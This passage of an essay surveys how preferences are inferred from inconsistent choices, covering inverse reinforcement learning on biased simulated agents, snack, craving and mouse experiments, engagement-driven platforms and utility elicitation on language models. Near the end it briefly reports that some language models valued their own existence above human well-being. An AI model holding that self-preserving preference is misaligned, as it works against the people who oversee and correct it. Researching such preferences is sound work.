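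| P*, discarding cued choices | The same, with evidence that the cue disrupts how she processes information | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| Cold-mode standard | Choices known to be free of the cue's influence | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| Combined utility | Choices at each intensity of the cue | x, y, z when calm; y, x, z when cued | x, y, z when calm; z, x, y when cued |
| Rubinstein and Salant's pairwise relation | Choices from pairs in every condition | Same as P* with all choices kept | Same as P* with all choices kept |
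| Rubinstein and Salant's underlying ranking | Her ranking in each condition and a theory of distortion (here, one exchange of neighbours at most) | Either x, y, z or y, x, z | x, z, y |
| Limited attention | Choices from many sets, and here also evidence of what she noticed | No ranking from choices alone | No ranking from choices alone |
| Minimal swaps | How often she makes each choice | x, y, z if the cue is present less than half the time; y, x, z if more | x, y, z if the cue is present less than a third of the time; x, z, y between a third and a half; z, x, y above that |
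| Goldin and Reck's consistent choosers | Many people's choices, with the cue assigned at random | A probability that she prefers x to y | Probabilities for x against z and y against z |
| Measured well-being | Reports or brain measurements after she has had each snack | Depends on the measurements | Depends on the measurements |
| Opportunity | Which sets are available to her | No ranking of snacks; a larger set is better | No ranking of snacks; a larger set is better |

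## Tests on simulated agents whose objectives are known

In a simulation, a researcher can write a program that acts on a chosen reward function and bias, give an inference method only the resulting behaviour, and compare the inferred reward with the one in the program. Researchers cannot run this check on people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that experimenters could ask volunteers for their reward functions, but experimenters who misunderstood the biases in those reports would stay wrong about what the volunteers wanted.

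The simulated agents stand in for people whom a machine is supposed to help. The researcher decides in advance which of the agents' choices are mistakes. A good score therefore means that a method can correct for a particular bias, but not that people have that bias or that it was right to call it one.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an observer that infers a simulated person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. The person walks around a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and a larger k means more impatience.

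Suppose that k is 1, that donuts give 8 units on arrival and cost 2 a step later, and that the café gives 2 on arrival and 10 a step later. When the donut store is three steps away and the café five, the donuts are worth 8/4 − 2/5 = 1.6 and the café 2/6 + 10/7 = 1.76, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth 8 − 2/2 = 7, and the café, now two steps away, is worth 2/3 + 10/4 = 3.17. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this, walks past the store and goes in. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and takes a longer route. (Being at the door isn't quite a cue in the sense used here, since it brings the donuts closer in time, but the reversal and the detour are much like those in Bernheim and Rangel's model.)

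The observer considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type, calculates how probable the observed walk is under each, and updates by Bayes' rule. If the person sets out towards the café and ends up in the donut store, the two main explanations are that the person chooses very noisily, or that the person is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts. A detour to the café suggests a sophisticated person. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, the person may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

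In one test, the person went to the donut store twice and the café once. The observer that accounted for time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. An observer that ignored it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Modelling the bias can therefore reverse the ranking suggested by the raw counts. But 0.59 is only weak support for a café preference, and it depends on the observer's prior for noise.

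Evans and colleagues also checked this inference against human judgement instead of a known reward. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% (±7 points) thought the person preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split. In both the model and the question, the person's preference means the undiscounted one. Someone who trusted the preference the person has at the door would accept the same account of the walks but draw the opposite conclusion about which preference to serve.

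### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues built the possible biases into their observer. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. One can train the network on known rewards until it plans as the demonstrator does. To infer an unknown reward, one then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward estimate until the network's policy matches the behaviour.

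Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions because behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward. They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps. In one version they also assumed they knew the rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 maps. They learned the planner from those maps and inferred the rewards on the other 1,000. In another version they knew no rewards but assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

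The maps were 14 by 14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. The six kinds of demonstrator were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, and overconfident or underconfident about where a move would lead. Each kind was tested with and without Boltzmann noise. The score was the true reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

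| How the observer models the demonstrator | Score, optimal demonstrator | Score, demonstrator with Boltzmann noise only | Average score, all twelve | Moves predicted on new maps, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
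| Network and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, without that starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning formula in place of the network | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% | 25.7% |

Without the optimal starting point, the method recovered almost nothing about the reward, but it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves better than any other method. The exact formula was the worst predictor, although it recovered that demonstrator's reward almost perfectly. High predictive accuracy is difficult for any method because several moves are often equally good. An analyst who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that was useless for helping the demonstrator.

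Shah and colleagues concluded that replacing exact planning with a network lost them much more than learning the bias gained. That is true when the exact formula suits the demonstrator, but with Boltzmann noise the formula's score fell to 8.7%, while both successful learning methods stayed above 90%. The biases themselves did little damage. The exact formula assumes no bias, yet it scored at least 96% on four of the five biased demonstrators without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is, which is nearly enough for a high score. A person whom a cue regularly diverts from the best option would not reveal it in this way.

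The assumption that the demonstrator always plans in the same way is also doubtful, because such a person might plan differently on two maps that differ only in whether a cue is present. If the maps with known rewards contained no cues, the learned planner would have no hot mode, and the method would probably attribute cued choices to the reward.

More recent work has mostly removed the technical obstacle. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it maps new behaviour directly to a reward without learning a planner. They prove that under standard assumptions this approaches the best possible inference as the data grow, and they report nearly the maximum score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. The method also works on simulated robot-arm tasks with continuous movements,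 which the earlier approach could not handle.

The method still needs examples with correct rewards, and the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. For a cue-triggered chooser, someone must decide what the correct reward is when the cue is present. A network will learn to disregard choices of B under the cue if the labels always rank A above B, and to follow those choices if the labels rank B higher whenever the cue is present. In either case, the network could score perfectly against the labels it was trained on.

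### Biases that reveal more than rationality does

Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational demonstrator is often not the easiest to learn from. They created biased demonstrators by changing terms in the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from its immediate reward and the value of what follows. For example, lowering the discount factor makes an agent short-sighted, and inflating the probabilities of good outcomes makes it optimistic.

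The simulations used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions, and gave the observer 64 candidate rewards. The observer knew the type and strength of the agent's bias and updated exactly by Bayes' rule. After 30 steps, the observer had learned more from a biased agent than from a rational one, at some strength of the bias, for every type except one. The exception was modelled on prospect theory, in which people feel losses and gains non-linearly. Strong optimism was the most informative. These results are for the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse.

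An observer learns little about a rational agent's reward when the agent would do the same thing under many different rewards. If A is better than B by 1, 2 or 3 units, a rational agent picks A every time. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks A 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so an observer with enough data can tell how much better A is.

In a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four rewards and varied how far ahead it planned. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward was, so the observer gained only 0.004 nats of information about the reward, out of a possible 1.386. When drivers planned three steps ahead, those whose reward put enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake, and the observer gained 0.696 nats.

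In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person in the irrational hot mode takes the drug whatever his rewards are, so that choice contains no information about them, unlike his earlier steps to avoid the cue.

When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, the results were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. A short-sighted agent might walk to a small reward nearby because it can't see the larger one further away. An observer that assumes the agent can see both will conclude that the two rewards are about equally good. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

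The same holds for the person in the earlier example who prefers A by 1 unit in cold mode and is in hot mode half the time. This person chooses A 36.6% of the time, so the standard estimate of the gap is −0.55. An observer who knows that hot mode always leads to B and occurs half the time can divide 36.6% by the share of choices made in cold mode. This gives a 73.1% rate of choosing A in cold mode, and so the correct gap of 1. An observer who thinks hot mode occurs 40% of the time gets 0.44, and one who thinks 60% gets 2.36. Both estimates are inaccurate but rank A and B correctly. But the observer needs an independent reason to believe in the hot mode, because a gap of −0.55 with no hot mode fits the same 36.6%.

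*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a person who sees an object in one room of a maze, has to remember it, and then walks to the matching exit. The person's memory decays and can become false, but they act sensibly on whatever they remember. The observer considers several rates of decay and simulates many possible memories for each. After every move, it gives more weight to the rates and memories that made the move likely. The observer recovered the true rate from fewer than 100 steps.

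This result is encouraging for inferring cue-triggered states, because the observer tracked a hidden state that changed over time and led the person into error. But the observer already knew the task, how the maze worked and the general form of the memory decay. It used a known objective to infer the memory lapse, whereas the objective and the state are usually both unknown when cues affect a person's behaviour.

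### One reward for each hidden state

Instead of naming a bias, an observer can assume that the person moves between hidden states and has a different reward function in each. In 2011, Babes and colleagues sorted whole sequences of behaviour by intention, without allowing the intention to change partway through. Later methods let it change at any step. A common version treats the hidden state as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and alternates between guessing the states and fitting the rewards:

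1. Choose the number of hidden states, K, and start with a guess at each state's reward function and at the probabilities of moving between states.
2. Use each reward function to calculate a Boltzmann policy for that hidden state.
3. For each observed step, calculate the probability that the person was in each hidden state, given the actions before and after it.
4. Refit each reward function to all the data, weighting every step by the probability that the person was in the corresponding state. Re-estimate the switching probabilities from the expected number of switches.
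5. Repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

Suppose we currently estimate that the person picks A 73.1% of the time in state 1 and 5% of the time in state 2, and stays in the same state from one choice to the next with probability 0.9. If the two states are equally likely at first and the person picks B, the probability of state 2 rises to 78%. It rises to 90% after another B, then falls to 24% if the next choice is A. A backward pass through the data revises these probabilities using later choices. If the choices, weighted by the revised probability of state 1, total 70 As and 26 Bs, the new estimate of that state's reward gap is log(70/26), or 0.99.

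The method uses runs of similar choices to separate the states, so it depends on each state lasting for a while. If hot mode occurs independently at each choice between the same two options, the data show only how often the agent chooses option A overall, and many pairs of states can produce that share. Recording the cue would help distinguish between these pairs.

In 2025, Ke and colleagues let the chance of switching depend on where the agent is and, over a short window, on its history. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the switching probabilities with a small neural network that summarises everything so far. The probability of hidden state k at a given step is then

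w_k = f_k π_k(a|s) / Σ_j f_j π_j(a|s)

where f_k is the network's estimate for state k and π_k(a|s) is the probability of the observed action under that state's reward. The network can take in features of the situation besides the agent's position, so an analyst could give it a recorded cue.

Sheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that models frustration. The agent heads for one corner of a 5 by 5 grid, and a hidden counter goes up by one each time it meets a barrier. The probability that it gives up and heads for the opposite corner is 0.15 times the counter, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the counter resets after a switch. This is close to a cue-triggered state, except that the trigger builds up over time.

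The new method fitted held-out behaviour best, and its estimate of the hidden state followed the growing frustration. Its network receives the current action as well as past ones, which may make the fit look better than it is. The gains in recovering the rewards were smaller. Under the "abandon" reward, the error in the value of states was 5.60 for the new method, 6.12 for a Markov chain method and 6.74 for a single-reward method. Under the "goal" reward, the errors were 2.40, 2.51 and 2.06, in the same order. Sheng and colleagues describe their method as the most accurate under both rewards, but in their own results the single-reward method had the lowest error under the "goal" reward.

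### How many objectives, and which one counts?

The analyst has to choose the number of states, K, and fit is a poor guide. When Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people operating robot arms, the fit to held-out data improved with every added state, from −1.81 with two states to −0.82 with six. They reported results for four states because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more.

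*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) avoids setting the number of modes, K, in advance. Its method groups sequences by how similar the behaviour looks, then fits one reward to each group. In the paper's experiments, this outperformed a method that needs K beforehand, which was run with K set to 3, 6 and 12. However, the behaviour-first method assigns each whole sequence to one group, so it would not separate a lapse from the rest of a person's evening. It also counts different strategies for the same task as separate modes with their own rewards, so finding two rewards is weak evidence that someone wants two different things.

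When a two-state model fits a cue-triggered person's behaviour well, it returns one reward that favours A, another that favours B, and an estimate of when each was active. This is useful for prediction, but the output does not mark either reward as authoritative. Swapping the two rewards and their switching probabilities leaves the fit unchanged, and the researchers supply names such as "goal" and "abandon". In the frustration test, both rewards were real because the researchers had programmed two. If they had programmed one reward and a cue that forced the choice of B, the method would still have returned a false second reward to explain those choices.

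A different model keeps one reward and lets the person's attention change. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from initial demonstrations and then requests more. The model assumes the same reward for both sets but separately estimates how closely the person attended to each feature of the task in each set. The same approach could be applied to drug use. If the pleasure of a drug is worth 3 and the harm to health −4, using it is worth −1 to someone who attends fully to both. If a cue cuts the attention to health to a fifth, using appears to be worth 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. A method with two hidden states could reproduce the same choices with two rewards, so the analyst's choice of model determines whether the cue appears to cause a lapse of attention or a change of objective.

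If an analyst decides that the cue causes mistakes, giving less weight to every choice made under it also discounts the choices in which the person resisted the cue. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes adjusting the rationality parameter β according to the response a person chose as well as the situation, so that choices that avoid the bias keep their influence.

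## Experiments and field studies on people and animals

The agents in this section are people and mice, and the observers are researchers or, towards the end, social media companies. These agents have no programmed reward to compare with an inferred one, so researchers need another way to check their inferences. They can control the agent's state, for example by approaching people just after lunch or restricting an animal's water. They can also ask people for their evaluation at a time when the cue is absent.

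### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose either fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps, to receive a week later. Some people chose just after lunch, when most would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Delivery was also set for one of these two times, making four groups of 50. When the experimenters came back, they denied knowing what anyone had chosen and let everybody choose again.

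| Hungry when choosing in advance | Hungry at delivery | Unhealthy snack chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy snack chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 92% |
| No | Yes | 56% | 88% |
| Yes | No | 44% | 82% |
| No | No | 26% | 70% |

(The last column combines the advance choices with the reported rates of switching.)

This design separates hunger at the time of choosing, which Bernheim treats as ancillary, from hunger at the time of eating. Expecting to be hungry at delivery raised the share of unhealthy advance choices by about 32 percentage points, and being hungry while choosing raised it by about 19. The first effect may reflect good planning, since a hungry person benefits more from a chocolate bar. The second is harder to justify, because hunger at the time of choosing has no bearing on a snack eaten the following week.

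Some of these people were probably making a mistake, but it is not obvious which ones. Among those whose snack would arrive when they were hungry, 56% of the people who planned on a full stomach planned to have junk food, and 88% took it. Their plans were worse than those of the people who planned while hungry if the right choice is the one they made on the spot, but better if the right choice is fruit.

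The biggest change in the table occurred without a change in hunger. Among people who were full on both occasions, the share choosing unhealthy snacks rose from 26% to 70%. Across all four groups, 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to junk food, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Impatience could produce this pattern. In an example from Read and van Leeuwen, a healthy snack gives 25 units of utility in the period when someone eats it and 200 in the next, while an unhealthy one gives 100 in each. If the person counts everything after the present at half its value, they prefer the unhealthy snack when choosing what to eat immediately, because it is worth 150 to them and the healthy one 125. When they choose in advance, all the utility is in the future, so they prefer the healthy snack, which is worth 112.5 compared with 100. An observer who recorded only hunger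 might attribute to it a reversal that mostly comes from having the food within reach.

Read and van Leeuwen doubt that these people mispredicted what they would want, since those who were full both times only had to consult their present appetite. They suggest that people demand self-control from their future selves but not from themselves now, like a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. If that is right, the advance choice is a kind of considered evaluation, but one that was easy to make because it was not binding.

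Asking for a plan may also have changed what people did. Among those who were hungry at delivery, and also among those who were full, the group that had planned more fruit took slightly more of it. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this only afterwards and suggest that people anchored on their plans. Time of day is also an imperfect stand-in for hunger, because people may be more tired at five o'clock as well as hungrier.

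### What craving does to prices

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) summarises a similar comparison with higher stakes, run by Badger and colleagues. Over eight weeks, 13 people recovering from heroin addiction took regular doses of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. They made real choices between cash and an extra dose to be received five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median value they put on the extra dose was $35 just after a dose and $60 just before one, when they were craving. When craving, they valued an extra dose available immediately at a median of $75.

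The future dose was the same whether or not the patient was craving when choosing, so the $25 difference looks like a mistake made in one of the two states. Under the cold-mode standard, the mistake is the choice made while craving. But the patients would be craving again in five days, and the choices they made while craving were closer to what they would pay then. Part of the gap between $60 and $75 may be due to impatience. The researchers concluded that addicts underestimate the effects of deprivation when they are not deprived.

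This complicates the idea of a considered evaluation. The patients were not craving when they gave the $35 figure, but they seem to have had a poor idea of what the craving would be like. They were better informed when they gave the $60 figure, but the craving was influencing them. The result also gives reason to doubt that payments to avoid a cue reflect everything at stake. With only 13 patients, though, the exact amounts deserve little weight.

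Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, looked more closely at what craving changes. They studied 29 patients on methadone, another heroin substitute, and scheduled one session shortly after a dose and one about 24 hours after the last dose. Before these sessions, each patient rated 40 everyday goods and snacks for how strongly they brought drug use to mind. The researchers then picked 12 items for each patient so that this rating was only weakly related to the items' general desirability. The patients bid up to $15 for one, three, five or eight units of each item, knowing that one of their bids would count for real.

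Patients reported more craving 24 hours after a dose. In the main analysis, a rise from no craving to the maximum added about $1.21 more to a patient's bid for the most drug-related goods than to the bid for unrelated ones. This difference fell to $0.80 (p = 0.049) once the researchers allowed for differences between the two sessions. They conclude that craving selectively raises the value of drug-related goods. But the regression also has a positive coefficient for craving by itself, so the evidence is stronger for a difference between the two kinds of goods than for no effect on unrelated ones.

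Comparing bids for different quantities helps to distinguish a change in value from a simple push towards an option. A simple push would raise the bid for one unit as much as the bid for eight. Biernacki and colleagues found that craving raised bids more for larger quantities (p = 0.04), which fits a change in value. In the experiments that Hogarth and colleagues reviewed, the effect of pictures did not depend on how much people valued tobacco at the time, so a day without methadone and a picture of a cigarette pack may work in different ways.

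These bids are fairly good evidence that craving changes what people want at that moment. They do not show whether the patients would enjoy the goods more, or whether they would stand by their bids the next morning. A patient who paid less attention to the drawbacks of drug-related goods would bid much the same way.

### People who reject what they are doing

Bernheim and Rangel repeat a published account of an addict who, during a craving, rushed out to find heroin while knowing that doing so would be disastrous for him. His considered evaluation and his cue-triggered choice existed at the same time, as we would expect if such choices are mistakes. This is harder to explain by changing tastes than the results of the experiments on hunger and craving. Those experiments compare evaluations made at different moments, and each could have been right at the time. But the addict's account is a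 single case, and his description might partly reflect how people in treatment learn to talk about relapse.

Bernheim and Rangel also cite smoking figures from 2000, when 70% of current smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day in an attempt to do so, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. Withdrawal is worst at the beginning, so many of those who relapse have already endured most of the discomfort of quitting. A smoker who steadily preferred smoking would have little reason to go through that repeatedly.

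The figures show a large gap between what smokers say and what they do, but this gap doesn't show that smoking is a mistake. It is easy to say yes to "Do you want to quit?" when there is no cigarette on the table. Attempts to quit are better evidence because they take effort, but they too may come from moments when the smoker feels strong.

### A hot state made with chocolate

Chesterley (2015), in *Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences*, tried to create a hot state in the laboratory. In his model, eating a little chocolate puts a person into a temporary state in which more chocolate is more appealing. He gave each of 148 Oxford students a container of about 65 grams of small chocolates to keep beside them during computer tasks. He asked a random selection to eat one piece first, and told everyone to have as many as they wanted.

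Eating the first piece had no detectable effect on how much the students ate overall (p = 0.633). Among the 52 students on a diet, those who had eaten it consumed about 9 grams more than the others, a large difference compared with the overall average of 19 grams. This difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.082), but became more significant when Chesterley controlled for other factors, such as how much each student liked chocolate in general. The effect on dieters did not differ significantly from the effect on the other students, so the experiment does not establish that dieters respond differently.

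Even if the effect on dieters is real, it might not involve a hot state. Once someone has broken a diet, the next piece does less additional damage to their resolution, so they may eat it without a change in taste or an error. Chesterley considers this kind of explanation and says his experiment cannot rule it out. He also found that the students who had eaten the first piece would accept about £0.38 less to wait a week for money. They were therefore more patient, whereas a hot state of general impatience would be expected to make them less patient.

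### Hidden states in thirsty mice

Researchers can control thirst in mice much more strictly than craving in people. In a dataset published by Rosenberg and colleagues in 2021, two groups of 10 mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. One location supplied water, and only one group was water-deprived.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, fitted hidden-state IRL, with one reward function per state, separately to water-restricted mice and mice with free access to water. They chose the number of states using a criterion that favours good fit but penalises extra parameters, which selected two states for each group. For the water-restricted mice, the reward led straight to the water in one state, which they named "thirsty", and back to the entrance in the other, which they named "tired".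 For the mice with free access, they found an "exploring" state and another "tired" state.

The difference between the groups is the best validation here. The algorithm had no information about which mice were thirsty, yet a water-seeking state appeared only in the group whose water the experimenters had restricted. The timing is also plausible, because the "thirsty" state was most probable at the start of a run and then faded. Good predictions of held-out behaviour provide weaker support, because how well a model fits behaviour is a poor guide to how many states an agent has.

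This evidence supports the difference between groups of mice better than the moment-by-moment states of any one mouse, which nobody measured independently. The water port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that wanted only water and had learned about the delay would have a reason to walk away after drinking. The algorithm might then infer a change of objective when the mouse was only waiting. A more direct test would be to let a mouse drink its fill before some runs but not others, and check whether its inferred state changed accordingly.

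The states found also depend on who does the analysis. Sheng and colleagues fitted three states to the water-restricted mice and found water-seeking, homing and exploring, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found no exploring state in that group. Ke and colleagues found similar states in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, but both teams used the same recordings, so this is not an independent replication. Sheng and colleagues also report that the inferred states last for plausible lengths of time and change around visits to the water port or home. In this experiment, however, they had penalised frequent switching and included the mouse's location in the network's inputs.

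Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to a task in which the objective probably stayed the same. Nine water-restricted mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly about 75% of the time, the experimenters moved the water to the other spout. Zhu and colleagues fitted three states to the mice's choices. In "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not, and chose correctly 86% of the time. In "disengaged", they chose at random after an error and were correct 64% of the time. In "exploration", they switched spouts regardless of the previous outcome and were correct 56% of the time.

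The thirsty mouse presumably wanted water throughout, and sometimes lost track of the task or checked whether the water had moved. It would be strange to conclude that it had three different goals just because the model gives each state its own reward function. In the labyrinth, the evidence for a change in taste therefore comes from the experimenters' control of thirst, not from the number of reward functions. Models with two and three states both fitted the spout data reasonably well, and Zhu and colleagues chose three partly because those states were easier to interpret biologically.

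Brain measurements offer a check that does not depend on behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice that roamed an arena without any explicit reward, then compared the average inferred reward with the average measured fluctuation in dopamine. The correlation was about 0.3, so each accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. The link is modest, but the dopamine signal was not used to fit the rewards. The result does not validate hidden states. Dopamine also seems more closely connected with wanting than with liking, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the inferred reward captures what is good for the animal.

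### Platforms that learn from their users

Somewhat like these researchers, a social media platform infers preferences from choices, but it also acts on what it infers. Its recommender system predicts which posts a user will click on or keep watching, and shows more of them. People make many of these choices on impulse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that wants to maximise its users' utility but can observe only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences because each has an impulsive self and a reflective self that want different things.

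A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a woman's reflective self decides whether to open an app, and that she opens it for a message worth 3 units. After the message, and after every clip that follows, her impulsive self goes on to another clip with probability p. Each clip costs her 0.25 units, because she has better uses for the time. The expected number of clips is p/(1 − p), so the visit is worth

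3 − 0.25 × p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.8, she watches 4 clips on average and the visit is worth 2. If the platform makes the clips harder to leave and p rises to 0.9, she watches 9 and the visit is worth 0.75. At 0.95 she would watch 19 and the visit would be worth −1.75, so if she foresees this, she stops opening the app. The platform sees engagement more than double, then drop to zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan derive the same pattern in their model, in which changes steadily raise engagement until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

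More engagement can also benefit the user. If each clip were worth 0.1 to her instead of −0.25, she would gain from watching more of them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* therefore concludes that the effect on welfare depends on which way the platform changes its content. The model explains how a platform could mistake an impulse for a preference, but it assumes that only the reflective self's utility counts.

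In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much phone use people would rather avoid. They studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a random group an app feature for limiting their own future screen time. Access to the feature reduced this group's use of the targeted apps, mainly social media, by about 16%, though nobody paid them to cut down. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

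The demand for limits is good evidence of a conflict, because people with no wish to restrain themselves could have ignored the feature. The 31% is the reduction the model predicts if self-control problems disappeared, and using it as a measure of the problem assumes that the plans people make for tomorrow are the right standard for what they do today. Someone who takes people's wishes while they are watching as the standard would accept the 16% but would not call the other use a problem. The experiment also suggested that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, in which case they would set looser limits than they need.

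In a 2023 audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked users about posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking and about posts in chronological order. The ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, although they slightly preferred its selection overall. This is evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ, but not that people dislike the ranking's selection as a whole or that clicking on an angry post is a mistake.

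Stated preferences depend on context too. People tend to give calmer and perhaps more respectable answers when a survey asks about one post at a time than when they are scrolling, much as they tend to choose fruit when picking a snack for next week. A user may sincerely say that he wants fewer angry posts and still be glad, during an election, to have seen some of them. A platform that ranked posts by survey answers would have to decide that those answers should count for more than what the user does while reading the feed. It could at least ask the same questions at different times and in different settings, and give more weight to the answers that stay the same.

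Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2024 to learn reflective utility, or how useful a session really is to the user, from return visits. They assume that the impulsive pull of a session fades quickly, while its usefulness keeps bringing the user back for much longer. If someone watches clips for two hours, opens the app again ten minutes later and then stays away for a week, the platform would infer that the clips were tempting but not very useful. Under these assumptions, the platform can use the timing of visits to tell the two motives apart without a survey.

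The assumption that people keep returning only to what is useful is weak, because a habit can bring someone back next week as reliably as a good experience can. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also paid some people to use social media less for a few weeks, and they kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Similarly, smokers return to cigarettes for years while saying they want to quit.

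## Choice experiments on language models

Researchers who want to know what a language model prefers cannot deprive it of water, but they can ask it the same question thousands of times in sessions that share no memory. A model in a fresh session has no earlier answer to anchor on, whereas Read and van Leeuwen suspected that their office workers had anchored on the snack they planned a week earlier.

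### How utility elicitation works

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a procedure that other teams have since adapted:

1. Write a list of outcomes, each a short description of a state of the world. Their list has 500, including "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property.
2. Show the language model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B".
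3. Repeat the question with the options in both orders, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
4. Use the answers so far to choose the most informative pairs to ask about next. (Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them is expensive.)
5. Fit a utility score to each outcome, and check whether the scores predict the answers on pairs left out of the fit.

The fitting step uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of each outcome o varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

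P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should pick x 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, it should pick x 76% of the time. The formula works much like the logit formula, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise. Adding the same number to every mean changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero.

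The procedure returns a score for every outcome even if the answers were random, so the check on left-out pairs matters. Mazeika and colleagues describe the answers as stated preferences, and nobody receives the outcomes chosen. The methadone patients who bid for snacks had a reason to take care because they knew that one of their bids would count, but a language model answering these questions has no such reason.

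### A ranking that holds together

The best argument for taking the scores seriously is that the largest models' answers were highly consistent. If language models only repeated opinions from their training text, we would expect inconsistent answers, since that text contains many conflicting opinions and hardly ever compares, for example, a parrot with a change in property law. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and looked for cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models the rate was below 1%, and it fell as models became more capable. Larger models were also more decisive and gave steadier answers when the framing of a comparison varied.

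Trhlik and colleagues, who are critical of the conclusions, report that the coherence also persisted when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, changed the capitalisation, phrasing and option labels, or put unrelated text in front. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the elicitation on seven newer models with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 fits.

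This is good evidence that one ranking can summarise a model's answers to this kind of question. The finding matters for safety because some of the rankings are unwelcome. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which a model valued its own existence more than human well-being, although its developers had trained it not to produce such outputs.

However, a low rate of cyclic choices does not rule out an effect of context. The woman choosing snacks made transitive choices both when calm and when near the bakery, yet her two rankings conflicted. A consistent ranking also need not reflect desire. Someone who has memorised a hotel guide can rank hundreds of hotels consistently without wanting to stay in any of them.

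### The position of the options

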